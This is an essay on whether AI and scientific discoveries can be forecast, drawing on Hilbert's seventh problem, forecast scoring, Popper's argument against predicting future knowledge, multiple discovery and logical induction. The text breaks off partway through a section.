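# Can we forecast what AI research will discover, or only that it will surprise us?

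## What it means to forecast a discovery

Forecasting a discovery means stating something about it before anyone has made it. Governments, companies and scientists do this when they choose which research to fund, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety do it when they decide which safeguards to have ready and by when. People have long disagreed about whether to trust such forecasts. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge, while forecasters point to their track records. The question is difficult partly because a forecast can be about whether anyone will make the discovery, when, by what route, or what they will find. A person can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

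### Hilbert's seventh problem

An algebraic number is a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The fraction 1/2 is algebraic, and so is √2, which solves x² − 2 = 0. A transcendental number solves no such equation, and proving that a particular number is transcendental is usually very hard. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert presented a list of unsolved problems at a congress in Paris. The seventh was to prove that an algebraic number other than 0 or 1, raised to an irrational algebraic power, is always transcendental, or at least irrational. One of his examples was 2^√2.

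The theorem was written down decades before anyone proved it. Leonhard Euler had suggested a narrower version in 1748, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Gelfond, Alexandr Osipovich* (2008). In *Mathematical Problems*, the English text of his lecture, Hilbert (1902) called one case of the claim "highly probable" because functions of this sort generally take transcendental values at algebraic points. He had no proof and expected finding one to be "very difficult". He correctly predicted that the solution must lead to "entirely new methods", but this gave mathematicians no starting point because he said nothing else about how to reach a proof.

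Hilbert was more definite about dates. Around 1920 he spoke to students in Göttingen about three famous problems, and one of them, Carl Ludwig Siegel, remembered what he said. Cosgrave's *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider* quotes the story from Constance Reid's biography of Hilbert. Hilbert said there had been much recent progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and he hoped to live to see it proved. He said the youngest people in the room might live to see Fermat's Last Theorem proved, but nobody present would live to see the problem of 2^√2 solved.

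The problems were solved in the reverse of the order Hilbert predicted. Rodion Kuzmin published a proof for 2^√2 in 1930, and Siegel, who had been in the room, had already worked out his own. Alexander Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently proved the whole theorem in 1934. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. The Riemann hypothesis remained unproved until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof found with the AI model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Hilbert had judged the problems by visible progress, which was reasonable, but it misled him because the problem with no visible progress needed only one more idea.

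Gelfond supplied that idea in 1929, drawing on the study of how fast functions of a complex variable grow. Cosgrave sketches the argument for the number e^π. If e^π were algebraic, the function e^(πz) would have an algebraic value at every point z = a + bi with a and b whole numbers, because there it equals (e^π)^a × (−1)^b. Gelfond expanded the function as a series built from its values at these points. The function grows slowly enough that the nth coefficient can be no larger than roughly e^(−n log n). But the coefficients would also be algebraic numbers of a restricted form, and any nonzero one must be at least roughly e^(−½ n log n). For large n, a nonzero coefficient cannot satisfy both bounds, so the coefficients must all be zero from some point on. That would make e^(πz) a polynomial, which it is not, so e^π is transcendental. Kuzmin then extended the method to real exponents such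 as √2.

Hilbert's lecture stated the theorem but contained none of this. The example also shows that no sharp line separates route from content. "Somebody will use complex functions" describes a route. If a forecaster keeps adding detail, the description eventually becomes Gelfond's proof, and the forecaster has made the discovery.

Even for a problem that mathematicians later solved, it was an open question beforehand whether a solution would come at all. Hilbert believed that every definite mathematical problem must end either in an answer or in a proof that a solution is impossible, but he admitted that no one had proved this. The first problem on his list, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, did not end as he had hoped, because logicians later showed that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it.

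### Event, content and trend forecasts

An *event forecast* is a probability or a date for a discovery described in advance, such as "a 30% chance of a proof of this conjecture by 2030". Hilbert's remarks to the students were event forecasts. An event forecast must describe the discovery clearly enough for people to agree later on whether it has happened. This is unusually easy for conjectures because the statement exists before the proof does.

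A *content forecast* is a statement, made before a discovery, of what will be discovered or how it will work. Hilbert's belief that 2^√2 would turn out to be transcendental was a content forecast about the result, but he made no such forecast about the proof.

A *trend forecast* extrapolates a measured quantity without specifying how the change will come about. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. A less familiar one is progress on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For a long time, mathematicians could prove it only for particular values of n. According to *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2023), they had proved it for n = 3, 4, 5 and 7, and their multiples, before 1840. Ernst Kummer then proved it for every n below 100. Harry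 Vandiver proved it for the primes below 157 by 1930 and, with an early computer, for those below 2,521 in 1954. Someone extrapolating from these results could have correctly predicted proofs for larger exponents but not the date of the general proof, because proving the theorem for any finite number of exponents leaves infinitely many unproved.

Skill at one kind of forecast need not carry over to another, so a single accuracy figure for "forecasting science" can hide large differences. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions for six AI models. Separate questions covered whether an advance would happen, which technical pathway would enable it, how one might achieve it, and when it would become public. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which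 newer models have since overtaken, picked the right pathway from four options 79% of the time on events after its training data ended, where guessing would get 25%. That score somewhat overstates the model's skill, because picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it. On the yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, the model was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Its predicted dates were on average nine and a half months too late.

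### Base rates, calibration and scores

Most forecasters start from a *base rate*, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. If mathematicians settled 10 of 100 comparable conjectures in the last decade, a sensible first estimate is that each one still open has a 10% chance of being settled in the next decade. The hard part is deciding what counts as comparable. Hilbert might have grouped the question of whether 2^√2 is transcendental with problems nobody knew how to approach, or with problems similar to ones Hermite and Lindemann had recently solved, and the two groups could have had very different base rates.

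One question from Wu and colleagues was whether, by December 2025, researchers would report that a certain type of compound strengthened the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 reasoned from base rates that such a new and narrow finding was fairly unlikely, and answered no. The finding appeared that month. This does not make the reasoning bad, because one outcome cannot settle whether the probability was right.

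Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts. A forecaster has good *calibration* if the things they give a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time. Of 50 discoveries they rate at 20%, about 10 should be made. If 25 are made, the forecaster has been far too sceptical.

Calibration alone is a weak test, though. Suppose 10 of 20 possible discoveries happen. One forecaster gives each a 50% chance and is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any of them. Another gives 90% to ten of them, of which nine happen, and 10% to the rest, of which one happens. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated and far more useful.

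The *Brier score* distinguishes them. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. In the example above, the forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and the better-informed one scores 0.09.

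*Surprisal* measures how surprising an outcome was to a particular forecaster. It is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave that outcome. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so an outcome they gave a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one they gave a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits.

The Brier score and surprisal diverge when someone gives a very low probability to an event that then happens. If the forecast drops from 1% to 0.1%, the Brier score barely changes, from 0.98 to 0.998, but the surprisal rises from 6.6 bits to about 10. At a probability of zero, the surprisal is infinite. Read literally, Hilbert's statement that nobody in the room would see 2^√2 settled gave that event a probability of zero. He surely did not mean it so strictly, but people often say "never" about discoveries, and the Brier score penalizes that mistake much less than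 surprisal does.

### The price of being specific

These scores compare forecasters who answer the same questions. When forecasters choose their own statements, a problem that Popper described for scientific theories also arises. The more content a statement has, the less probable it is. Popper's *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) illustrates this with two statements, that it will rain on Friday and that it will be fine on Saturday. Together they contain more information than either alone, and are less likely to be true. If the chance of rain on Friday is 50%, and the chance of a fine Saturday after a wet Friday is 60%, the combined forecast has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Each added detail multiplies the probability by at most 1.

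The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper thought science should prefer improbable theories, because a theory with more content is less probable but can be tested in more ways. He also wanted theories to come close to the truth. A forecaster's job is more awkward than that of Popper's scientist, because the people who use a forecast want it to be both detailed and reliable.

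Consider two forecasts that somebody could have made in 1920:

- Within twenty years, number theorists will find something that surprises their colleagues.
- By 1935, someone will prove that 2^√2 is transcendental, using the growth of functions of a complex variable.

Both forecasts would have come true. A well-informed person in 1920 might have given the vague one a 99% chance and the specific one perhaps 1 in 1,000. Those probabilities correspond to surprisals of about 0.01 bits and 10 bits. A young mathematician could have used the specific forecast to decide what to study, while the vague one wouldn't have changed anyone's plans.

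This is why a high hit rate can mean very little. A forecaster who makes a hundred vague statements will get about 99 right. Another who makes ten specific statements, each with a base rate of 5%, and gets three right has a hit rate of only 30%. But the second record is much more impressive, because someone with no special knowledge would expect to get at most one right. "AI research will surprise us" is a vague forecast, so getting it right is weak evidence of foresight.

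Even on a fixed set of questions, a hit rate can make a forecaster look better than it is. In the test by Wu and colleagues, answering "no" to every yes-or-no question would have been right 57% of the time, more often than any of the six models. A hit rate therefore needs to be compared with the best score possible on the same questions without any knowledge of science.

How much detail to ask of a forecast depends on the decision it will inform. A hospital preparing for a cyberattack needs to know whether to keep offline copies of its records. A forecast of the exact software flaw would add little to that choice, though the engineer who has to repair the flaw would need it. Adding detail makes a forecast less likely to be correct, with no benefit if the decision doesn't require that detail.

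### What AI research discovers

People use "discovery" loosely in AI, and they may mean any of these:

- **New methods for building AI**, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.
- **New abilities in trained systems**, such as skill at finding security flaws in software, which developers may notice only when they test a finished model.
- **Results in other sciences reached with AI**, such as a proof or a candidate drug.

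One event can belong under two of these headings. When a model finds a proof, the proof is both a result in mathematics and evidence that the model can do mathematics of that difficulty. The forecasts still differ, because someone could have been confident that a conjecture was true without expecting a machine to help prove it.

Safety policy depends mostly on abilities, because what an AI system can do largely determines what harm it can cause or help someone else cause. A new training method matters for safety mainly through the abilities it produces and how cheaply it produces them. Scientific results matter mainly as evidence of ability, except for results that are dangerous in themselves, such as instructions for making a pathogen more contagious. Abilities are also a practical basis for policy, because a developer can test whether a model has one without understanding why training produced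 it. A company can therefore promise to add a safeguard if a test gives a certain result.

Abilities are harder to forecast than proofs in that they are harder to define precisely. Hilbert's problem was stated exactly, so everyone could agree when Gelfond had solved it. "Can help a novice build a weapon" doesn't specify how much help, how reliably, or compared with what the novice could already find in a library. Someone has to settle those terms before an event forecast about the ability means anything. Nor can anyone make an event forecast about an ability that nobody has thought of yet.

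## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Karl Popper thought that logic alone could prove that nobody can predict new knowledge of any kind. His purpose was political. He wanted to argue against *historicism*, his name for the belief that history follows laws or patterns that social scientists can use to predict its future course. Marxism was his chief example, because Marx held that capitalism must break down and give way to socialism.

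### Popper's five steps

Popper had most of his case against historicism by 1935, but he thought it showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he announced a refutation. It has five steps, which *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the preface, sets out:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
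2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for historical prediction.
5. Therefore historicism has a misconceived aim, and it collapses.

McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* that steps 1 and 2 are premises and each later step follows from earlier ones. He gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who argued from the knowledge of his day that population growth would end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births.

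The conclusion depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper's short argument for that step was that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if somebody in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper found this argument convincing but admitted that it was not a proof, and said he had worked one out elsewhere.

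He also wrote that the argument does not rule out every kind of social prediction. Economists can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. It therefore does not rule out estimating how many people will turn sixty next year, since this year's discoveries can hardly change how many people are fifty-nine.

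### Why a predictor cannot get ahead of itself

Popper published the proof in a two-part 1950 paper, "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics", and returned to it in *The Open Universe* (1982). The proof applies to calculating machines as well as to people. Popper argued that a predictor inside the world cannot calculate its own future results before it reaches them, even if the present state of the world and the laws of physics determine everything that follows.

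Imagine a machine that receives a complete description of itself at noon and must print, by one o'clock, everything it will have worked out by two. Predicting is part of its work that afternoon, so it has to account for its own steps, and then for the steps it spent accounting for them. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has the same trouble with his autobiography. After a year of writing, he has covered one day of his life and has another year to write about.

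Without a short cut, a machine that tries to predict its own future results reaches the prediction no sooner than the result. If it takes a short cut and finds at one o'clock a result it was due to find at two, it has made the discovery at one, and there is nothing left to predict. Popper extended this reasoning to a society of predictors who exchange their results, because such a society is in effect one large predictor. If one member works out tomorrow's discovery today and tells the others, the society has made the discovery a day early.

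The biologist John Maynard Smith accepted this much. In *The Open Universe*, his review of the book for the London Review of Books, he called it reasonable that "no calculator can predict its own future with certainty". The objection about probability below depends on the words "with certainty".

Not every part of the 1950 paper has held up. One of its arguments used a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, which implies that a consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer to predict whether it would later be able to settle the consistency of the information it would then hold. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) reply that an engineer could build a better predictor that refuses mathematical questions and prints an error message, which anyone could predict. They classify Popper's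 other two arguments as concerning the limits of a predictor's information about itself, and note that Popper himself seems to have found his case not fully convincing.

They defend a simpler argument, which other philosophers developed in the 1960s and 1970s and which works even against a predictor with unlimited memory and computing power. The predictor must print, at a fixed time, whether a voter in a referendum will choose 0 or 1. The voter sees the prediction and always does the opposite, so either prediction will be wrong. The predictor may know that it will print 0 by default and that the voter will then choose 1, but if it prints 1 instead, the voter will choose 0. The voter need not be human or have free will, because a few lines of code could do the same.

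Philosophers draw different lessons from this. Izolda Takács argues that scientific determinism contradicts itself because self-prediction is impossible, and considers this a stronger argument against determinism than quantum mechanics. Rummens and Cuypers think the voter's choice is fully determined. In their view, an observer outside the universe could predict it correctly if the prediction never reached the voter, and the problem arises only for a predictor inside the same universe. Their reading seems better, since nothing in the example requires an uncaused event.

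Such proofs refute the idea of a perfect predictor by finding one event that it gets wrong. They do not show that every prediction fails, or even that most do. Research also rarely behaves like the contrary voter. Predicting that 2^√2 is transcendental, for example, does not affect whether it is.

Publishing a forecast can still change what researchers do, and so hasten, delay or prevent a discovery. McDonough similarly argues that Marx, by publishing his theory of the weaknesses of capitalism, allowed capitalists to read it and change their ways.

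### The wheel, and the difference between prediction and prophecy

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a conversation set in the Stone Age. One person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because they have just invented it themselves. MacIntyre concluded that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that saying what a wheel is amounts to inventing it.

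MacIntyre was arguing against social scientists and managers who claimed to predict human affairs. Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* traces this criticism of the human sciences through several decades of MacIntyre's work. MacIntyre restricted the wheel argument to *radically new concepts*, which people lack the words for until somebody invents them. He also thought historians could explain such an invention afterwards, even though nobody could have predicted it.

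MacIntyre's argument works when the idea is the hard part, as with the wheel. A good description of a wheel nearly tells you how to make one, which is unusual. "A medicine that cures malaria" and "a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental" both describe their objects quite well without helping anyone to produce them. The argument fails in cases like these, where people have the idea but lack the means.

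The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper closely, distinguishes prediction from prophecy in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A prediction follows from a good existing explanation, as the prediction of an eclipse follows from the theory of gravity. Prophecy is claiming to know what nobody can know yet. A *Times Higher Education* review of the book describes prophecy as resting on "the inability to imagine future knowledge".

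One of Deutsch's examples is the physicist Albert Michelson, who said in 1894 that physicists had discovered the more important fundamental laws and that new discoveries were very unlikely to replace them. Quantum theory and relativity arrived within about a decade. Deutsch thinks prophets tend to be too pessimistic because they can see future problems but not the solutions people have yet to find.

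Deutsch goes further than Popper's proof, claiming that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect it. He points out that people in 1900 had never conceived of nuclear power, so they had no view of how likely it was. This is a good reason not to expect probabilities for things nobody has thought of, but it doesn't show that probabilities are worthless for things people can already describe. In 1900, for example, mathematicians already had the idea of proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

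Deutsch's two claims are also in tension. If predictions made from present knowledge are usually too pessimistic, a forecaster can learn this from past cases and correct for it. The corrected forecast would be a probability about a future that new knowledge will affect. In his interview with Walker, *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch objects more broadly to Bayesianism, the view that it is always rational to represent beliefs as probabilities. The next section discusses whether probabilities for unproved statements make sense at all.

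### The argument line by line

Popper's short argument is easier to test with the dates written in. Let *t* be the date of the forecast and *t′* a later date. Let *d* be a statement of what somebody discovers between the two. One way to reconstruct the reasoning is this:

1. People know *d* at *t′*, but nobody knows *d* at *t*.
2. To predict the discovery, a forecaster must state *d* at *t*.
3. To predict it scientifically, the forecaster must also derive, from what people know at *t*, that they will know *d* at *t′*.
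4. People can only know what is true. So anyone who can derive that people will know *d* can also derive *d*.
5. The forecaster therefore knows *d* at *t*.
6. This contradicts line 1, so nobody can scientifically predict the discovery at *t*.

The reasoning is valid if one accepts every line. The self-prediction proof closes an apparent loophole in line 3 by showing that a society cannot calculate the result of its own research early and still have the discovery left to make. MacIntyre reaches the contradiction sooner, at line 2, because he thinks that for a radically new concept, stating *d* already makes the discovery.

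One objection is that line 1 is true only because of how it defines "future knowledge". Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers on an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The remark is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, if "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it today, but it doesn't follow that any particular thing people will know in the future is unknown today.

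The natural reply, also made in a Mises Wire article, is that past discoveries have surprised people so often that more surprises are nearly certain. But this extrapolates from experience, and Popper had promised a refutation on strictly logical grounds. Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper against several critics in the journal *Synthese* in 2004, but he too concluded that the argument rests on a weak form of historicism. This may be because Popper's conclusion about history depends on knowledge continuing to grow and to matter, which is itself a broad historical prediction.

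#### Somebody else may already know

Line 1 requires that nobody knows *d* at the time of the forecast. A teacher can predict that a class will discover by Friday that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, because the teacher already knows it. Similarly, a company that has tested an unreleased AI model can predict much of what outsiders will discover when they get access to it.

A follower of Popper can accept all this. Popper's argument is about what a whole society can know of its own future, and the teacher and the company are part of society. Once one member has the result, the discovery has already happened, and the others just haven't heard about it yet. The point still has practical value, because people who ask for forecasts usually want to know what they themselves will learn, and the best-placed forecaster may be someone who has already seen the answer.

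A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a human mathematician may reach a theorem years earlier, but it will then have discovered the theorem, so Popper's claim still holds. Speed doesn't defeat the contrary voter either. Rummens and Cuypers consider a predictor so fast that the voter has no time to react to its final answer. They point out that it could do as well by waiting until just before the vote, and a prediction made that late hardly counts as one. If the predictor has to commit to an answer at a fixed earlier time, the voter can still respond.

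A discovery could also come early if someone predicted it without understanding it. Perhaps a vast physical calculation could predict the ink marks that a scientist will put on a page next year. Colleagues could then start reading those marks now, and if they understood them, they would make the discovery before the scientist did.

#### Knowing the question without knowing the answer

Line 2 requires the forecaster to state the discovery, but many forecasts are useful without stating it. A year before NASA's New Horizons spacecraft flew past Pluto on 14 July 2015, planetary scientists could say with great confidence that they would soon have a much better figure for Pluto's diameter. They knew how they would measure it and, almost to the day, when they would get the figure. They did not know what the figure would be, and it turned out to be about 2,370 kilometres.

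The example shows the difference between knowing that people will know *that d is true* and knowing only that they will know *whether d is true*. I can conclude that *d* is true from the first, but nothing about *d* from the second. Popper's reasoning applies only to the first, so "we cannot predict the growth of knowledge" is false if it means that nobody can predict when and how people will learn the answer to a particular question.

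The flyby is an unusually easy case because the spacecraft was already on its way and measuring a diameter required no new idea. Forecasters could be confident because they knew the method worked. They have less to go on when researchers still have to invent the method, and nobody could have scheduled Gelfond's idea the way the flyby was scheduled.

Television is an intermediate case. Mises Wire notes that people predicted it at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. But in a 1908 letter to *Nature*, the engineer Alan Archibald Campbell Swinton proposed that cathode-ray tubes could be used at both the sending and receiving ends, though he had no working system. Later television did use such tubes, so he had correctly predicted part of the route. One could also say that he had invented part of television. Popper's argument would apply to what he left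 for others to work out, which was most of the work.

A forecaster can also list the possible answers. In 1900 mathematicians knew that 2^√2 was either algebraic or transcendental, so they could state both possible discoveries in advance. MacIntyre's argument does not apply here, because stating a theorem does not prove it.

Lists can make a forecast look more impressive than it is, though. Every proof is a string of symbols. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are 50^10,000 strings of 10,000 symbols, a number with about 17,000 digits. If a conjecture has a proof of that length, a list of all these strings contains it, but the list is useless because nobody could find the proof there. Picking the right string at random would have a surprisal of about 56,000 bits. A useful list has to be short, and making a short one that includes the right answer takes a lot of knowledge.

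This is another reason for caution about multiple-choice tests of scientific forecasting, such as the one by Wu and colleagues. The people who wrote the questions already knew what had happened, so they could include the right answer among the options. Someone forecasting before the discovery has no list that is guaranteed to contain it.

#### Predicting what people will accept

Line 4 assumes that people can only know what is true. Popper thought that scientists could never be certain of a theory, and he used "knowledge" more loosely, to mean roughly what people accept as part of science. In that sense of the word, line 4 fails, because people can predict that a theory will be accepted without having any good reason to believe it. A chemist who thinks a fashionable theory is wrong can still know enough about colleagues to predict that they will accept it within five years.

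This objection succeeds, but it covers little of what people want from a forecast of discovery. The chemist can only predict the acceptance of a theory that somebody has already proposed. If nobody has proposed it, the chemist has to think of it first, and the argument about stating *d* applies again. The forecast may also affect the outcome, since an influential chemist who announces that everyone will soon accept the theory could win converts or provoke resistance. Popper called this influence the *Oedipus effect*, after the prophecy that helped to bring about the events it foretold.

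#### Certainty and probability

Line 3 requires a derivation, as in Popper's model of scientific prediction, where one deduces what will happen from universal laws and known conditions. Few forecasters of research would claim to do this. They might say that a proof has a 30% chance of appearing by 2030 without knowing who will find it or how. Such a forecast neither contains the discovery nor implies that the forecaster could make it, so lines 4 and 5 do not follow.

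Probability also weakens the paradox of the contrary voter. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it, as long as their reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *p* that someone will prove a certain conjecture by 2030. A higher *p* attracts more mathematicians to the problem, so the true chance becomes 0.1 + 0.5*p*. If the forecaster announces 20%, the true chance is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2, which is also 20%. The contrary voter rules out a correct forecast by switching abruptly from one choice to the other.

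This removes a supposed logical barrier to forecasting, but it doesn't show that anyone's probabilities are good. Judging that requires forecasters' track records.

#### Predicting limits

Some critics accept Popper's step 2 but deny that it has the consequences he drew. Peter Urbach questioned Popper's reasoning in a 1978 paper, "Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?". One weak point is the move from "knowledge influences history" to "nobody can predict history". People may be able to predict some important things about the future even if they can't predict *everything* important about it, a point made in Mises Wire.

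Rozov (1997), in *In memory of Sir Karl Raimund Popper*, thinks Popper was arguing for something already obvious. New religions, ideologies and forms of leisure also influence history, he says, and nobody can predict those scientifically either. Outside isolated systems such as the solar system, even natural scientists can usually predict only the limits within which events will fall. Rozov wants forecasters of history to do the same, and to state which discoveries would push events outside those limits. If they can't rule out such a discovery, they should widen the limits and accept a less precise forecast.

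Rozov's example is air pollution in Tokyo, which was once growing at an alarming rate. Someone who treated the growth as a law would have been wrong, because the city raised penalties on polluters every year and invested in cleaner technology until the trend reversed. A forecaster following Rozov's approach would have described the growth as a trend that held under certain conditions, and named what could end it.

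We can also predict some limits on what future research will discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper viewed scientific laws as prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine, so anyone who accepts the law can predict that no engineer will build one. Mathematicians can make even firmer predictions. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, nobody will ever use them to prove or refute the continuum hypothesis, the first problem on Hilbert's list.

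These are real predictions about the content of future knowledge, and Popper's argument doesn't rule them out, because they use only what people know now. They are as reliable as that knowledge, which even in physics leaves some room for surprise, as Michelson found.

### Discoveries that several people made

Different people often have the same new idea at about the same time, which would be surprising if new ideas were wholly unpredictable leaps by individuals. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In a smaller example, Kuzmin and Siegel each proved that 2^√2 is transcendental, and Gelfond and Schneider then each proved the general theorem, which solved Hilbert's seventh problem.

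In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. They concluded that inventions are largely inevitable. They thought an invention needs people of sufficient ability and earlier inventions to build on, and that once both are present somebody will make it. For example, somebody was going to build a steamboat once there were boats and steam engines.

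The sociologist Robert Merton took the idea further in "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961). He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two people or groups and 51 involved three. Merton argued that even discoveries with a single discoverer are potential multiples. Scientists often drop a line of work when they learn that somebody else has finished it, and their unfinished work goes unpublished. Other discoveries looked unique until historians read somebody's private papers. Henry Cavendish, for example, found several laws of electricity but never published them, and others later rediscovered them.

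However, multiple discoveries do not prove that discoveries are inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Probability theory implies that about 368 apples will have no one reaching for them, 368 will have one person, 184 will have two and 61 will have three. The last two figures are close to Merton's counts of 179 double and 51 triple discoveries. So chance alone could produce the pattern, even if more than a third of the discoveries within reach were never made.

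The fit doesn't show that science works like this. Researchers can see which problems look promising and crowd around them, and they often stop working on a problem when somebody else announces a solution. Merton's counts therefore probably understate how many people were on course to make the same discovery. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton also listed only discoveries that people made, leaving out ideas that were within reach but that nobody had, so their lists can't show how often success was likely.

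A discovery can be close to inevitable without anyone at the time being able to foresee it. The state of mathematics around 1920 may have made a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental likely, but Hilbert, who knew the field as well as anyone, expected none in his students' lifetimes. After Gelfond published his method for e^π in 1929, a specialist who read it could reasonably have expected a proof for 2^√2 within a few years. But anyone who understood the method well enough to predict this could also have started on the proof, as Kuzmin and Siegel did.

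Multiple discovery supports a limited kind of forecasting, because it suggests that a result often depends less on one irreplaceable person than on the methods and problems a field shares. A forecaster can study those without knowing what any particular researcher is thinking. This helps more with predicting whether a result will come soon, once its main ingredients are public, than with predicting its content, because "the same discovery" is often a loose description. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but with different notations and justifications. A correct prediction of "a general method for finding tangents and areas" would not have included those details.

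### What the argument establishes

Popper's reasoning establishes that nobody can know the full content of a discovery before someone has made it, and that no predictor can calculate all its own future results before reaching them. These limits have different consequences for the four questions one can ask about a discovery.

| Question | What the argument rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
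| Whether someone will make it | Naming in advance a discovery that depends on a concept nobody has yet | Any forecast about a discovery that people can already describe, including a nearly certain one |
| When | Finding the date by calculating the whole course of the research, because the calculation would deliver the discovery early | Dates for planned measurements, and probabilities for other dates |
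| By what route | A complete account of how to get there, if following it is all that the discovery requires | Partial accounts, such as which existing method is likely to work |
| With what content | Knowing in full what nobody has yet found | Lists of candidates, probabilities for each, and results that present knowledge excludes |

The argument is strongest against predicting the content of a discovery and weakest against predicting whether someone will make a discovery that people can already describe. Logic did not prevent Hilbert from giving a sensible probability that mathematicians would settle by 1950 whether 2^√2 is transcendental, but he had no good way to estimate it.

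## Giving odds on results nobody has yet

Hilbert called part of his seventh problem highly probable before anyone had a proof. The standard laws of probability don't allow that judgement, because they require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Theorems follow from the axioms of mathematics, so anyone certain of the axioms must be equally certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved. A perfect reasoner in 1900 would have given the transcendence of 2^√2 a probability of 1, and a mathematician who said 90% would have violated these laws.

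But the standard theory deals with a different kind of ignorance. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. The output might depend on a coin toss you didn't see, in which case thinking won't help. Or the program might work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which you could settle by calculating, without learning anything new about the outside world. The paper calls uncertainty about the digit *logical uncertainty*.

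Uncertainty about whether a conjecture is true is also logical, but uncertainty about when someone will prove it is only partly logical, because the date depends on who decides to look for a proof as well as on how hard the proof is.

### A market in unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the standard laws of probability with a rule about betting. They imagine a market with a share for every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Every day, a slow theorem-proving program adds the statements it has proved to a public list.

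The traders are computer programs that take the price history each day and output how many shares of each statement to buy or sell. Only *efficiently computable* traders matter, meaning those whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This excludes a program that settles every hard question by brute force before trading.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader has only a limited sum at risk until the theorem prover lists the statement, and then makes 50 cents a day without risk. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market, and a *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

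Traders can make money without knowing what a statement means. If a conjecture costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents, and together they are sure to be worth $1. If prices meet the criterion, bargains like this can't last indefinitely.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such prices. Their algorithm goes through all the efficient traders, limits their budgets and combines them into one large trader, including more of them each day. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost nothing. This works only if traders' orders change smoothly with prices. Otherwise a statement such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" would have no workable price, since traders would buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other. With smooth trading, the prices of such statements approach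 50 cents. A reasoner can therefore give probabilities even where self-reference makes perfect prediction impossible.

### Prices that run ahead of proofs

In the most relevant result, a program can quickly produce the nth theorem on a list, though the theorem prover may take a million years to prove it. The price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches $1 as n grows.

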